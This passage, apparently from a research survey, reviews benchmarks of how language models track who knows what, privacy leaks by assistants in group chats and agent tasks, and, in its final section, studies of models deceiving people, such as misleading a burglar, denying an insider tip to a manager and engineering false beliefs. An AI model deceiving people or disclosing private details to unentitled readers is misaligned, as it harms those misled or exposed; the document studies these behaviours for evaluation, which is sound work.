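| | Current belief | Earlier belief | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 71.3 | 40.9 | 76.1 |
| **Mistral Large** | 65.7 | 40.0 | 75.1 |
| **Ministral 14B** | 64.9 | 30.0 | 77.8 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 68.5 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | 55.0 | 15.6 | 53.6 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 57.9 | 12.1 | 47.2 |
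| **Average** | 63.9 | 27.7 | 67.5 |

The average for earlier beliefs is close to chance, but the two smallest models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. They must have favored a particular wrong answer, most likely the new belief, which is one of the options in the example that Nguyen and colleagues give. The larger models usually identified when the belief had changed, and a ten-turn conversation is short enough that nothing should get lost. Of the four causes, bad updating therefore fits best. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to interference in human memory, where new information gets in the way of old.

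It's less clear that the problem has to do with beliefs. The researchers didn't ask matching questions about facts that change, such as what a price was before it went up, and models might do just as badly on those. The wording may also mislead models, because a typical question asks for someone's belief "before the update at turn 4", which directs attention to the turn where the new belief appears. When asked simply what somebody believed at a given turn, the six models averaged 50%, though many of those beliefs may never have changed.

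Some items may also be ambiguous, because the characters' hidden thoughts drive the conversations and a character might never voice the old belief. A language model checked that the questions were answerable, but no people took the test. All six models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the gap may have narrowed since.

### When the text gets longer

If models reliably track who knows what, longer texts should hurt their answers about beliefs no more than their answers about facts. FANToM allows a rough check because each conversation has a short version of about 300 words and a full version of about 540. GPT-4's score on factual questions was only slightly lower with the full version, falling from 62.9 to 61.0. Its scores fell more for choosing the right belief (73.3 to 65.9), for listing who could answer (37.8 to 25.9) and on the "All" measure (12.3 to 4.5).

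So the favourable prediction failed here, at least for GPT-4. But the full conversations also contain more arrivals and departures, which make it harder to work out who has access to what information, whatever the length. The factual score is also a crude way to detect mistakes, because it measures how many words an answer shares with the official one.

*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can keep a record going for a long time. In its belief-tracking task, people walk between rooms and carry objects around. After every step, the model has to write down where a certain person and a certain object are, whether the person can see the object, and where the person now believes it is. The researchers added steps until the correct record was about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens long. The table gives the percentage of stories for which the entire record was correct.

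| | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100 | 77 | 0 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 92 | 71 | 28 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 87 | 45 | 0 |

One wrong entry fails the whole record, so accuracy inevitably falls as records get longer. If a model's error rate per step stays the same, its success rate on a record four times as long should be the original rate to the fourth power. For Gemini that gives 0.71⁴, or 25%, which is close to the 28% it scored. For GPT-4o it gives 35%, but the model scored zero, so its error rate per step must have risen. Ye and colleagues also split the longest records into quarters and supplied the correct record up to the start of each. Models still did worse in the later quarters, so their own earlier mistakes can't fully explain the decline.

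The researchers examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures on the longest records and found that 19 came from wrong inferences about where a person or object had moved. GPT-4o seldom misjudged whether someone could see an object in the same room. Most of these errors were therefore failures of entity tracking. In this task, mainly the answers got long. The longest inputs averaged only about 4,100 tokens, or 3,000 words, whereas GPT-4o scored 91% on a test of finding facts in 128,000 tokens.

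### A hundred events

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, kept the answers short and made the stories longer. Their program, StorySim, generates sequences of events such as "Bob enters room_2". Characters who are in the same place see where the others go when they leave, and characters elsewhere don't. In a later version of the study, with models from 2026, each story had 100 events and one question in two forms:

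- **Belief:** Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- **Fact:** When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?

The fact and belief forms of the question have the same correct answer, but every model did much better on the fact form, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 family. On the belief form, GPT-5.4 beat the much older GPT-4 by only nine percentage points. Twelve students averaged 96% on belief questions about StorySim stories.

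A model that can answer the fact form has kept track of the relevant event. However, the fact form also identifies that event, Alice's departure from a room where both men could see her, while the belief form leaves the model to work out which event matters. The difference between the two scores therefore mainly measures the step of inferring from events who had access to what information, and that is where these models failed. Some errors didn't fit this pattern. GPT-5.4 got 19 of the 100 fact questions wrong but answered the belief form correctly for 10 of those 19 stories.

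Length probably isn't the main source of difficulty in StorySim. GPT-4 got only 75% of first-order questions right on random stories of just five events, but answered perfectly on a Sally-Anne story of the same length. Getachew and Saparov also varied how long Alice stayed put after Bob last saw her before moving again without his knowledge. They found no sign that models favoured her latest location. The most common wrong answer was the first room where the two characters had met. A general bias towards recent information can't explain both this result and the one in DToM-Track, where the newest belief seemed to displace the old one.

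In many of the StorySim failures, the model never named a room. GPT-4 often replied that there wasn't enough information, though the prompt stated that there was. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconstruct the story event by event, flag a possible mistake in it, start again, and run out of space before answering.

### More characters

Getachew and Saparov added characters to a story while keeping it at 100 events. This barely changed how accurately GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered first-order belief questions, although a full record of who knows what grows quickly with the number of people. GPT-4 improved on the matching fact questions.

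The design may explain this. In a story of fixed length, each extra character leaves fewer events for the others, so Bob and Alice appear less often and their movements become easier to follow. A question about Bob's view of Alice also requires tracking only those two, however many other characters there are. On FANToM's second-order belief questions, GPT-4 similarly scored 66% when a question involved two people and 67% when it involved three. Neither result measures how well a model would do if it had to get everyone right at once. FANToM's list questions come closest to this, and models find them hardest.

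### Novels

Novels suit tests of long-range tracking because readers have to remember for hundreds of pages who has learned a secret, but not every test based on novels uses long texts. *EvolvTrip* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces *LitCharToM*, a set of 2,539 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o wrote about the beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions of characters in 20 classic novels. In the main comparison, models read only the current segment of the plot. The best models, including DeepSeek-R1, scored about 71%, compared with 25% for guessing, and did slightly worse on beliefs than on the other three categories.

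The researchers then added notes on the character's state of mind, which raised the best scores to about 74%. Since GPT-4o wrote both the notes and the questions, the notes may have given away some of the answers. Many of the questions are also about interpretation, such as how a character feels about a rival, and have little to do with who has heard what.

*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) uses texts closer to book length to compare memory systems for writers. The researchers work for Pocket FM, which publishes serial fiction. They used five private serials of 50 chapters each and wrote 176 questions that require evidence from at least two chapters. Some ask who knows a secret and when they learned it, and others ask about the order of events or whether later chapters followed up on an early hint. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all the questions using only the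 evidence that each system retrieved.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Passages found by ordinary search | 17.6 |
| Facts from Graphiti, a general-purpose memory for AI agents | 57.4 |
| Records from the researchers' own system | 89.8 |
| The chapters that contain the answer | 100 |

Claude answered every question when given the right chapters (last row), so its failures with other evidence came from missing facts, not from misjudging what characters could know. Giving it all the earlier chapters, about 80,000 tokens, worked no better than giving it the researchers' selected records. The full text contained the answers, but Claude evidently did better with the relevant chapters alone.

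This result can be read as encouraging, because better search can solve the problem of finding the right passage. But giving a model the right chapters also shows it which scenes matter, much as StorySim's fact questions do. The scoring was also lenient, counting an answer as correct if it contained at least half of the important words in the official one. Claude could perhaps name the right secret, be wrong about who knew it, and still earn the point. Saifullah and colleagues also chose questions that a single passage couldn't answer, which guaranteed that ordinary search would do badly.

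### What a longer test would have to hold fixed

Most of the texts in these tests are short. A StorySim story with 100 events has 300 to 400 words, about the same as a short FANToM conversation, and the longest set of inputs in *LongProc*'s belief-tracking task averages about 3,000 words. People in conversation speak about 9,000 words an hour, so these texts are all much shorter than the transcript of an ordinary meeting. Only the test on serials uses texts that long, with roughly 60,000 words of earlier chapters, but it wasn't designed to separate errors about access from other errors.

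Longer texts usually also have more characters, more comings and goings and more changes of mind, any of which could lower a model's score. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would keep the decisive events, the characters and the questions the same, and vary only the amount of irrelevant text. They could place the launch meeting in transcripts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 words, in which the same four colleagues discuss budgets and holidays. Testing the effect of the number of characters would need a separate experiment, with each person's share of the events held constant.

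Asking several short questions about the same moment would then show what caused an error. Suppose that the next morning Chloe tells Ben about the new date.

| Question | Correct answer | What a mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Ben when Ana told Chloe the news? | Out of the room | A lost fact |
| Did Ben hear Ana's news at the meeting? | No | Wrong access, if the model knows he was out |
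| When does Ben think the launch is now? | Friday | Bad updating, if the model knows Chloe told him |
| When did Ben think it was before Chloe told him? | Wednesday | Bad updating, if the model knows he missed the news |

People would also have to answer the questions with the text in front of them, and researchers would drop any item on which careful readers disagree. The test would also need a control version in which Ben stays in the room. If, as the transcript grows, a model's answers about where Ben was get worse as fast as its answers about what he heard, it is losing track of the text. If at 100,000 words it still answers correctly that he was out of the room but starts to say he knows Ana's news, the length is making it worse at tracking who knows what.

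## Whether tracking holds when the model is one of the participants

All the tests so far of how well tracking lasts asked a model outside the scene about somebody's beliefs, but a participant isn't asked such questions. Suppose a model plays Ben in a simulation of the launch meeting, and its prompt contains the whole scene, including the news that Ana gave Chloe while he was out. If a colleague asks which evening Ben will be working late, the model should answer "Tuesday", although it has just read that the launch is on Friday.

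Or suppose the model is an assistant that all four colleagues use, and Dev has told it that he is on leave for surgery. If Ben asks when Dev will be back, the model should give the date without the reason. The model speaks as itself here, but it has to track who told it what and who will read its reply.

### Speech that a character can't understand

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests the first situation. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character gets the Spanish sentence, which it can translate, and a description of the scene that lists the character's languages.

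A model might mention a warehouse by luck. To allow for this, Zhang paired every scene with a twin in which only the hidden object and place were different, and scored each reply as

net use = (1 if it names its own scene's object or place) − (1 if it names the twin's)

A model that guesses should score about zero on average, because it will name the twin's fact as often as the real one. A model that always repeats the hidden fact scores 100 percentage points. In other scenes, the speech is in English but marked as inaudible to the character. Control scenes give the character access to what is said, for example through a working translator, to check that the model still reports what the character is allowed to know.

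Across 11 open-weight models, net use averaged 67 points for foreign speech and 72 for inaudible speech. When Zhang asked in a separate prompt whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. Net use was still 68 points on the scenes that models got right. Two models often misread the label for inaudible speech, so some of their leaks came from misreading it. In one reply, the character complains that "I can't understand a word they're saying" and then adds that it was something about the parking lot.

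Zhang asked the larger models only the most direct question, about what was said. The first two columns of figures show net use on that question.

| | Foreign speech | Inaudible speech | Reports what the character does know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **11 open-weight models (average)** | 82 | 87 | 88 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 71 | 78 | 94 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 26 | 8 | 99 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2 | 9 | 100 |
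| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 2 | 2 | 99 |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | 100 |

So the best models can solve the task without becoming reluctant to share information. The weaker models' problem also goes beyond speech. In a second set of scenes, the open-weight models used hidden actions at 61 points and other people's private messages at 72. When four of them also had to choose where a character would search, changing the hidden location made them choose the new place 49 to 63 points more often, though the character couldn't have known about it.

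### The same boundary in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B had a net use of 51 points for inaudible speech in the first set of scenes but at most 4 in the second. To find out why, Zhang swapped features of the first format into the second, one at a time. For Gemma, the first format's arrangement of the scene data was enough to raise net use from 0 to 62 points, and to 96 on a fresh set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the character description was the feature that raised net use, from 9 to 68 points.

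With four features swapped at once, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. None of these tests changed what the character could hear. A model that consulted a record of the character's knowledge before speaking should have been unaffected, so Gemma and Qwen probably didn't get their low scores in the second format by using such a record.

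Zhang's explanation is that models have read a lot of fiction, in which the narrator translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what characters failed to notice. Models are therefore more used to continuing a scene from the narrator's position than from a character's. In support of this, models that wrote the character's line as the scene's author leaked only 6 points less than models that played the character.

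### What stops the leak

Reasoning before answering helped some models a great deal and most hardly at all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 26 to 3 points for foreign speech at a higher reasoning setting, and Qwen3.8-27B improved from 73 to 18 for inaudible speech. But reasoning made no difference for foreign speech on average across seven open-weight models. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse, from 63 to 89.

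Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points. Having the model first list what the character could perceive, then answer from the list, worked better, cutting net use by 65% on average. But this depended on the list being right, and GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden facts in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

The only complete fix was Zhang's "character view", which replaces each inaccessible event with whatever the character could still observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Net use fell from 61 points to zero, and models reported permitted information as often as before. This is the same idea as SimToM, except that the program running the scene already has correct records of who can perceive what, so the model doesn't have to track it. Zhang's scenes are short and contain one hidden fact each, so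 keeping several secrets from several people may be harder, even for GPT-6 Sol.

### Recognising a boundary and respecting it

In Zhang's scenes the forbidden information is in the prompt. It can also come from the model's training, as when a model playing a historical figure answers questions about modern technology. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. In one set of questions, the model is asked whether the character has heard of a modern concept or of somebody outside the character's world, and the right answer is always "no". In another set, it is asked for a fact about the same concept or person, with four possible answers and the option of declining. Declining is always correct.

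| | Recognises the boundary (%) | Declines to answer (%) | Recognises it but answers anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 91 | 19 | 72 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 87 | 45 | 50 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 94 | 64 | 34 |

The researchers then checked whether the models had the knowledge they should have suppressed. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 recognised the limit of its character's knowledge but went on to correctly answer a question about someone the character shouldn't have known. In 510 of those cases, it also got a related question right when it played that person, so its answers were very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

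A model that can state a boundary but fails to apply it shows the same gap as the one between explicit and applied questions. But CHARM has no questions that the character should answer, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A multiple-choice question also looks like a quiz, and a model may drop the role to pass it.

In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem. Their test, KBF-QA, has 4,386 questions about eight novels. For 2,442 of them, the character could know the answer at that point in the book, and for the other 1,944 the character should decline to answer. For example, Inspector Lestrade shouldn't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street while Lestrade was elsewhere.

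They also built ReverieMem, a memory system that stores each character's own scenes in the first person, labels every other fact with the characters who could know it, and retrieves only what the current character is allowed to see.

| | Answers what the character knows (%) | Declines what the character doesn't know (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **No retrieval** | 36 | 38 |
| **Ordinary search of the book** | 64 | 10 |
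| **ReverieMem** | 68 | 81 |
| **ReverieMem without access limits** | 55 | 50 |
| **ReverieMem with shuffled access labels** | 31 | 77 |

Ordinary search made the model better informed but much worse at staying in character, because the search retrieved answers whether or not the character could have known them. ReverieMem's advantage is partly built in, since the labels that control its retrieval also determine which questions it should decline. When the labels were shuffled as a control, the model declined about as often, but its score on what the character did know fell by more than half. A model will often decline when the relevant fact is missing, even if it is missing for the wrong reason, so a high refusal rate isn't evidence of tracking unless the model also answers the questions it should.

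### Teams that have to pool what they know

A character in a role-play can avoid leaks by keeping quiet, but a member of a team has to share information. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studied a simulated Lego task in which language models play three Directors and a Builder. Each Director sees a different side of a finished structure. The Builder sees none of these sides and places the blocks by following the Directors' instructions. All four can see the board.

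A good instruction has to fill the gap between what the Director sees and what is already built. The researchers formalise this using Grice's maxims, which hold that cooperative speakers are truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as needed. Let *S* be the facts an instruction states, *V* the facts in the Director's private view, and *B* the facts already true of the board. Everything in *S* must be in *V*, something in *S* must be missing from *B*, and

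|*S* ∩ *V*| / |*S* ∪ (*V* − *B*)| = 1

If two facts are missing from the board and the instruction states one of them, the ratio is 1/2. Taken literally, the formula penalises Directors for describing one block at a time, which is how the game works, so it is better read as an ideal than as a test of good play.

The experiment includes controls that separate the difficulty of building from the difficulty of sharing information. A single GPT-4.1-mini Builder with all three views raised completion by 62 percentage points. When Directors gave the instructions, the gain was 10 points if everyone could see all three views and 6 points if the views were private. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that splitting the information makes coordination much harder still, but the difference between 10 and 6 is within the margin of error. The drop from 62 to 10 is clear, though communication may not explain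 all of it, because the single Builder also received suggested moves based on the finished structure.

Some of the errors do involve keeping track of what others need. Directors whose side was already complete kept giving instructions about it, and moves failed more often when the Builder followed those instructions. Everyone could see the board, so these Directors only had to compare it with their own view to see that their side was complete. Other instructions described the Director's view inaccurately, which doesn't involve tracking anyone's beliefs.

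Prompting the Builder to consider whether each instruction was truthful, relevant, clear and informative raised the gain from 6 to 9 points with GPT-4.1-mini Directors, but made no significant difference with GPT-5.4-mini Directors. These are small models, and the study has no comparable scores for people.

### One assistant for a whole group

An assistant in a group chat has to remember who said what, because the right answer can depend on who is asking. For example, an engineer who works on language models and one who works on logins mean different things by "token". In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) generated long workplace conversations with many participants and tested systems that store such conversations for an assistant to search later. GPT-5 answered the test questions using what each system retrieved.

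The best memory system, Hindsight, got 46% of the questions right. A plain keyword search of the original messages got 43%, which beat the other four memory systems. No method exceeded 28% on questions about decisions that had changed, or 38% on terms that mean different things to different people. Several of the memory systems were designed for one user. They tend to compress a conversation into separate facts, which can lose the record of who said what or overwrite one person's view with another's.

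The system failed to retrieve the message GPT-5 needed in 41% to 79% of the questions that had an answer in the conversation. GPT-5 had the message and still answered wrongly in only 7% to 24%. Most of the failures therefore came from the memory design, before GPT-5 could track anything. On ambiguous terms, however, accuracy mostly stayed below 40% even when GPT-5 had the right message. The scores also make ordinary questions look harder than they are, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that a retrieval-based assistant had already failed.

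### Private information

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* (2004) holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting where someone first shared it. An assistant could appropriately mention Dev's surgery to the human resources department but not in a reply to Ben. It needs to track who has the information and who will see its reply, but even if it does this perfectly, it can misjudge who is entitled to know.

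In two tests from 2024, ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, models disclosed information in violation of privacy norms they could state when asked. Models still do this in newer tests. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) puts an assistant in a workplace group chat, where it speaks for one employee and has notes about that person's health, family or immigration status. With no special privacy instructions, GPT-5.5 revealed private information in 49% of 562 conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. Smaller open-weight models did so in 58% to 69%.

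Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, come closer to measuring tracking, because they label which colleagues are allowed to know each fact. They gave each user a separate agent and told the agents to prioritise privacy. Over three runs, Claude Fable 5.1 exposed 10% of the facts that should have stayed hidden from a colleague, GPT-6 Astra 13%, and the older Kimi-K2.5 34%. Human annotators agreed with the labels in only 81% of cases, so some of these disclosures may have been acceptable.

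The highest leak rates come from *AgentCIScope* (2026), in which Guo, Chen and colleagues gave agents office tasks involving email, calendars and documents. Claude Opus 5 leaked information in 33% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code and 44% in another framework, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94%. These rates are a poor estimate of how often agents leak in everyday use, because the researchers wrote instructions that encourage oversharing and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked.

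### Eagerness, instructions and memory

A model may disclose too much simply because it was trained to be helpful. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how such training can lead a model to volunteer details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Researchers can test for this by comparing what a model tells someone who should have the information with what it tells someone who shouldn't. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated both kinds of conversation and found that models shared information with entitled recipients when it was needed, but also with people who weren't entitled to it.

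Zhang varied how strongly the question invited a disclosure. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what was said, and 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. The request therefore explains less than half of the leak.

Researchers also have to check whether a model leaks less only because it has become less helpful. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), safety training lowered the leak rate of Microsoft's Phi-4 on PrivacyLens from 38% to 32%, but the rate among helpful replies fell only from 42% to 41%.

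Unclear instructions explain more, at least for the strongest models. On MuPPET, the strictest privacy prompt reduced GPT-5.5's leaks from 49% to 9%. The share of useful answers fell much less, from 82% to 66%, so the model wasn't merely saying less. The same prompt reduced Qwen3 8B's leaks only from 69% to 58%. Zhang's results for open-weight models were similar. Even after a sentence stated outright that the character didn't speak the language, six of the 11 models had a net use of 39 to 69 points.

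Putting everything in the prompt, with no memory system, tests whether memory design causes models to disclose forbidden details. *HEAMS* (2026) did this on 729 tasks. Models disclosed 51% of the forbidden details with everything in the prompt and 46% to 53% with three common memory systems, so those systems weren't the main cause. With a fourth system, which recalled only what the task needed, models disclosed 17% of the forbidden details but also far fewer of the permitted ones. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses a narrower control that reorganises the memories without changing their content.

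Sharing a memory among users creates a separate risk of leaks. When Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol's agents a shared memory as well as their private ones, the proportion of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. Leaks also build up over time. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen3 model had leaked about 26% of protected details after 48 tasks. But that measure counts a detail as leaked if the model ever disclosed it, so it would rise with the number of tasks even if the model's judgement stayed the same.

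The best control for testing whether a model tracks its audience keeps the conversation and the secret the same and changes only who will read the reply. Ruzzetti and colleagues did this and told the model who shouldn't receive the information. GPT-5.5 leaked the secret in 14% of replies to one person and 27% of replies to the group. Eagerness and memory should have affected both versions equally. Most of the other models also leaked more in groups, although Llama 3.1 8B leaked slightly less.

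To look for the cause of the leaks, the researchers asked the models separately who was in the conversation, who already knew the secret, whether a particular person should be told, and whether the whole group should be told. They attributed each leak to a mistake on the easiest question the model got wrong. The Llama models often lost track of who was present. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most leaks came with a wrong answer about the whole group or with no wrong answers. This method can't establish the cause of a leak, because a model that answers a question wrong may have leaked the secret for another reason, and one that answers correctly when prompted may not work out the answer unprompted.

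Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that strong models often misjudge what a task requires. With all the information in one prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 36% of private details attached to something useful, such as the medical appointment that explains why somebody is unavailable from 10 to 11. Supplying a version without the private detail, along with a privacy label, reduced these disclosures substantially, but whoever supplies them has already decided what the recipient needs to know.

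## What tracking failures mean for deception evaluations

Safety researchers often test whether a model will mislead people on purpose by giving it a reason to deceive someone and counting how often it does. That count depends partly on how well the model tracks who knows what. A model that is wrong about what its target knows can look more or less honest than it is.

### What a deceiver has to know

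*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Suppose a model plays Chloe after the launch meeting and wants Ben to finish testing by Tuesday. Ben asks whether the launch is still on Wednesday, and the model says yes.

Telling Ben "Wednesday" is an attempt to deceive him only if the model represents the launch as being on Friday. Otherwise, it is passing on a mistake. The model also has to represent Ben as not knowing the new date, because "Wednesday" wouldn't fool someone who had heard Ana's news. And it has to predict that he won't find out in time, even though he could open Chloe's minutes and see the new date. So a deceiver has to represent what the target knows and could find out.

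The first half of that requirement is familiar from psychology. Keller and Eisenmann, following Wimmer and Perner, note that an agent can't intentionally create false beliefs without understanding that others can hold them. Accordingly, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, expect a strategically deceptive model to represent the recipient's beliefs. The second half of the requirement is an inference from the definition.

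Simpler kinds of deceptive behaviour don't require tracking what the target knows. A stick insect fools birds with its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play, only because whining has opened the door before. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably isn't modelling what the owner believes. Researchers can test a language model similarly by changing what the target knows and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

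Some researchers define deception by its effects instead. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action could benefit the system. This definition makes sense for studying harm, because a misled user is worse off whatever produced the message. A model can deceive in this sense without tracking anyone's knowledge, so the rest of this discussion concerns the stricter definition.

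### Error, omission and role-play

A false statement can come from chance. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and denies doing so, which looks like a cover-up, though nothing in the program depends on what anybody believes. Language models also choose their words partly at random. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models a written log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. When the sampling settings allowed false answers, about one answer in five was false, even though the models usually gave the true answer a higher probability.

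Omission is harder to classify, because people leave things out for many innocent reasons. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for made-up content, but only 18% test for omission. They explain that a test of omission has to specify what the model should have said. That depends on what the recipient already knows, so the test's designer also has to track who knows what.

In role-play, it may be unclear whether the model has anyone to deceive. MASK, a test of model honesty, includes a scene in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks whether some documents are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face calm. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini was probably writing fiction. One could also argue, though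 they don't, that the only real reader is whoever wrote the prompt, who already knows about the breach.

### Burglars and double bluffs

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024) provides the best-known early evidence that models can deceive. In one task, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive item, and the model, whose goal is to prevent the theft, has to point to one. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98% of the time. In a similar task with labels on boxes, it chose the misleading label every time. ChatGPT's rates on the two tasks were 90% and 98%, while most older models were near chance.

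These tasks required little tracking of who knew what. The prompt included the goal and the fact that only the model knew what was in the rooms. As Shkolnikov points out, GPT-4 had to reason from the burglar's ignorance but didn't have to discover it.

In a harder version, a friend warns the model that the burglar expects a trick. The model should now point to the right room, so that the burglar goes to the wrong one. GPT-4 did this only 12% of the time, and chose the corresponding label 62% of the time. When Hagendorff told it to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, the figures rose to 70% and 73%. Models often lost track of which item was where, so the low scores reflected confusion more than honesty.

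Another problem with the design is that the double bluff and the honest answer are the same in the harder version, so a model that always told the truth would have scored 100% for deception. ChatGPT scored 6% and 3%, apparently because it treated the harder version as the easier one. If so, the scoring recorded its attempts to deceive as "non-deceptive".

### Arranging what somebody sees

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models can create beliefs through actions. They adapted ExploreToM, the program that Sclar and colleagues used to generate difficult stories. The model gets a goal, such as making Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. One solution takes three steps:

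1. Send Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception, which she can't see.

The researchers used 120 goals in each of five settings, for a total of 600 tasks. Of these, 440 involved a false belief, some required a belief about another character's belief, and some combined up to three goals. Forty people did 15 tasks each. The researchers also wrote a question version of every task, in which a model read a story where the goal had already been achieved and had to answer every question about it correctly.

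| | True-belief goals achieved (%) | False-belief goals achieved (%) | False-belief question versions passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 88 | 80 | 77 |
| **People** | 89 | 55 | – |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 64 | 48 | 81 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 77 | 36 | 81 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 69 | 34 | 84 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 88 | 0.2 | 10 |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 86 | 0 | 7 |

The two Haiku models could evidently move characters and objects around, since they did about as well as human participants on true beliefs. But they almost never managed to make a character miss something. GPT-5 did much better than the human participants on false beliefs, even though the participants had passed two practice tasks to qualify. However, its scores varied more between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception, which Slater and colleagues take as a sign that it may rely on associations between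 words.

The experiment measures ability, so it can't show how often a model would choose to deceive. The prompt told the models which beliefs to create, the characters went wherever the models sent them, and nobody had a motive.

A game in Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) comes closer to a real choice, because the model decides whether a lie is worth half a point. Players watch objects move between containers, and one of them then has to name what a container holds. Before that, the model can give up half a point to tell another player something. Lying to an opponent makes sense only if the opponent believes the truth, because an opponent who is already wrong will answer incorrectly anyway. Models that reasoned before acting were much better at choosing when to lie. Without reasoning, models tended to volunteer information even when it would help an opponent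 or when a teammate already knew it.

### Changing only what the target knows

Shkolnikov directly tested whether a target's knowledge affects a model's preference for concealment. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B played a stock trader who had acted on a secret tip about a merger. The models were then asked whether they had received non-public information. In one version of the prompt, Amy, the manager, knew only what was in the trader's report, while in the other she had already seen the message containing the tip. Hiding the tip brought no financial advantage in either version.

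On average, Gemma's preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The difference depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. A follow-up that varied how the prompt described Amy's belief was inconclusive. So Amy's knowledge made a difference, but the experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

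The prompt told the models what Amy knew. In most realistic tests, a model would have to infer this. If it wrongly concluded that Amy had seen the message, it would presumably be more candid, as Gemma and Qwen were when she really had seen it.

### Two ways to misread a result

Suppose the model playing Chloe misses the line about Ben's phone call and assumes that he heard Ana's news. Ben asks whether the launch is still on Wednesday. A lie wouldn't fool Ben if he had heard the news, so the model truthfully replies that the launch is now on Friday. An evaluator records an honest answer, but the same model might have lied if it had realised that Ben didn't know.

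Now suppose the evaluator asks the model to send Ben a summary of his tasks for that week, and checks whether the summary mentions the new date. The model leaves the date out because it treats Ben as already knowing it. The evaluator knows that Ben missed the news and records concealment, although the model wasn't trying to hide anything.

Both misreadings come from over-attribution, which is common in tests such as FANToM. Judging from how deception tests work, the same mistake about Ben would lower the measured deception rate in a test that counts lies and raise it in a test that counts omissions. A model could therefore look honest on one test and secretive on the other with the same aims in both.

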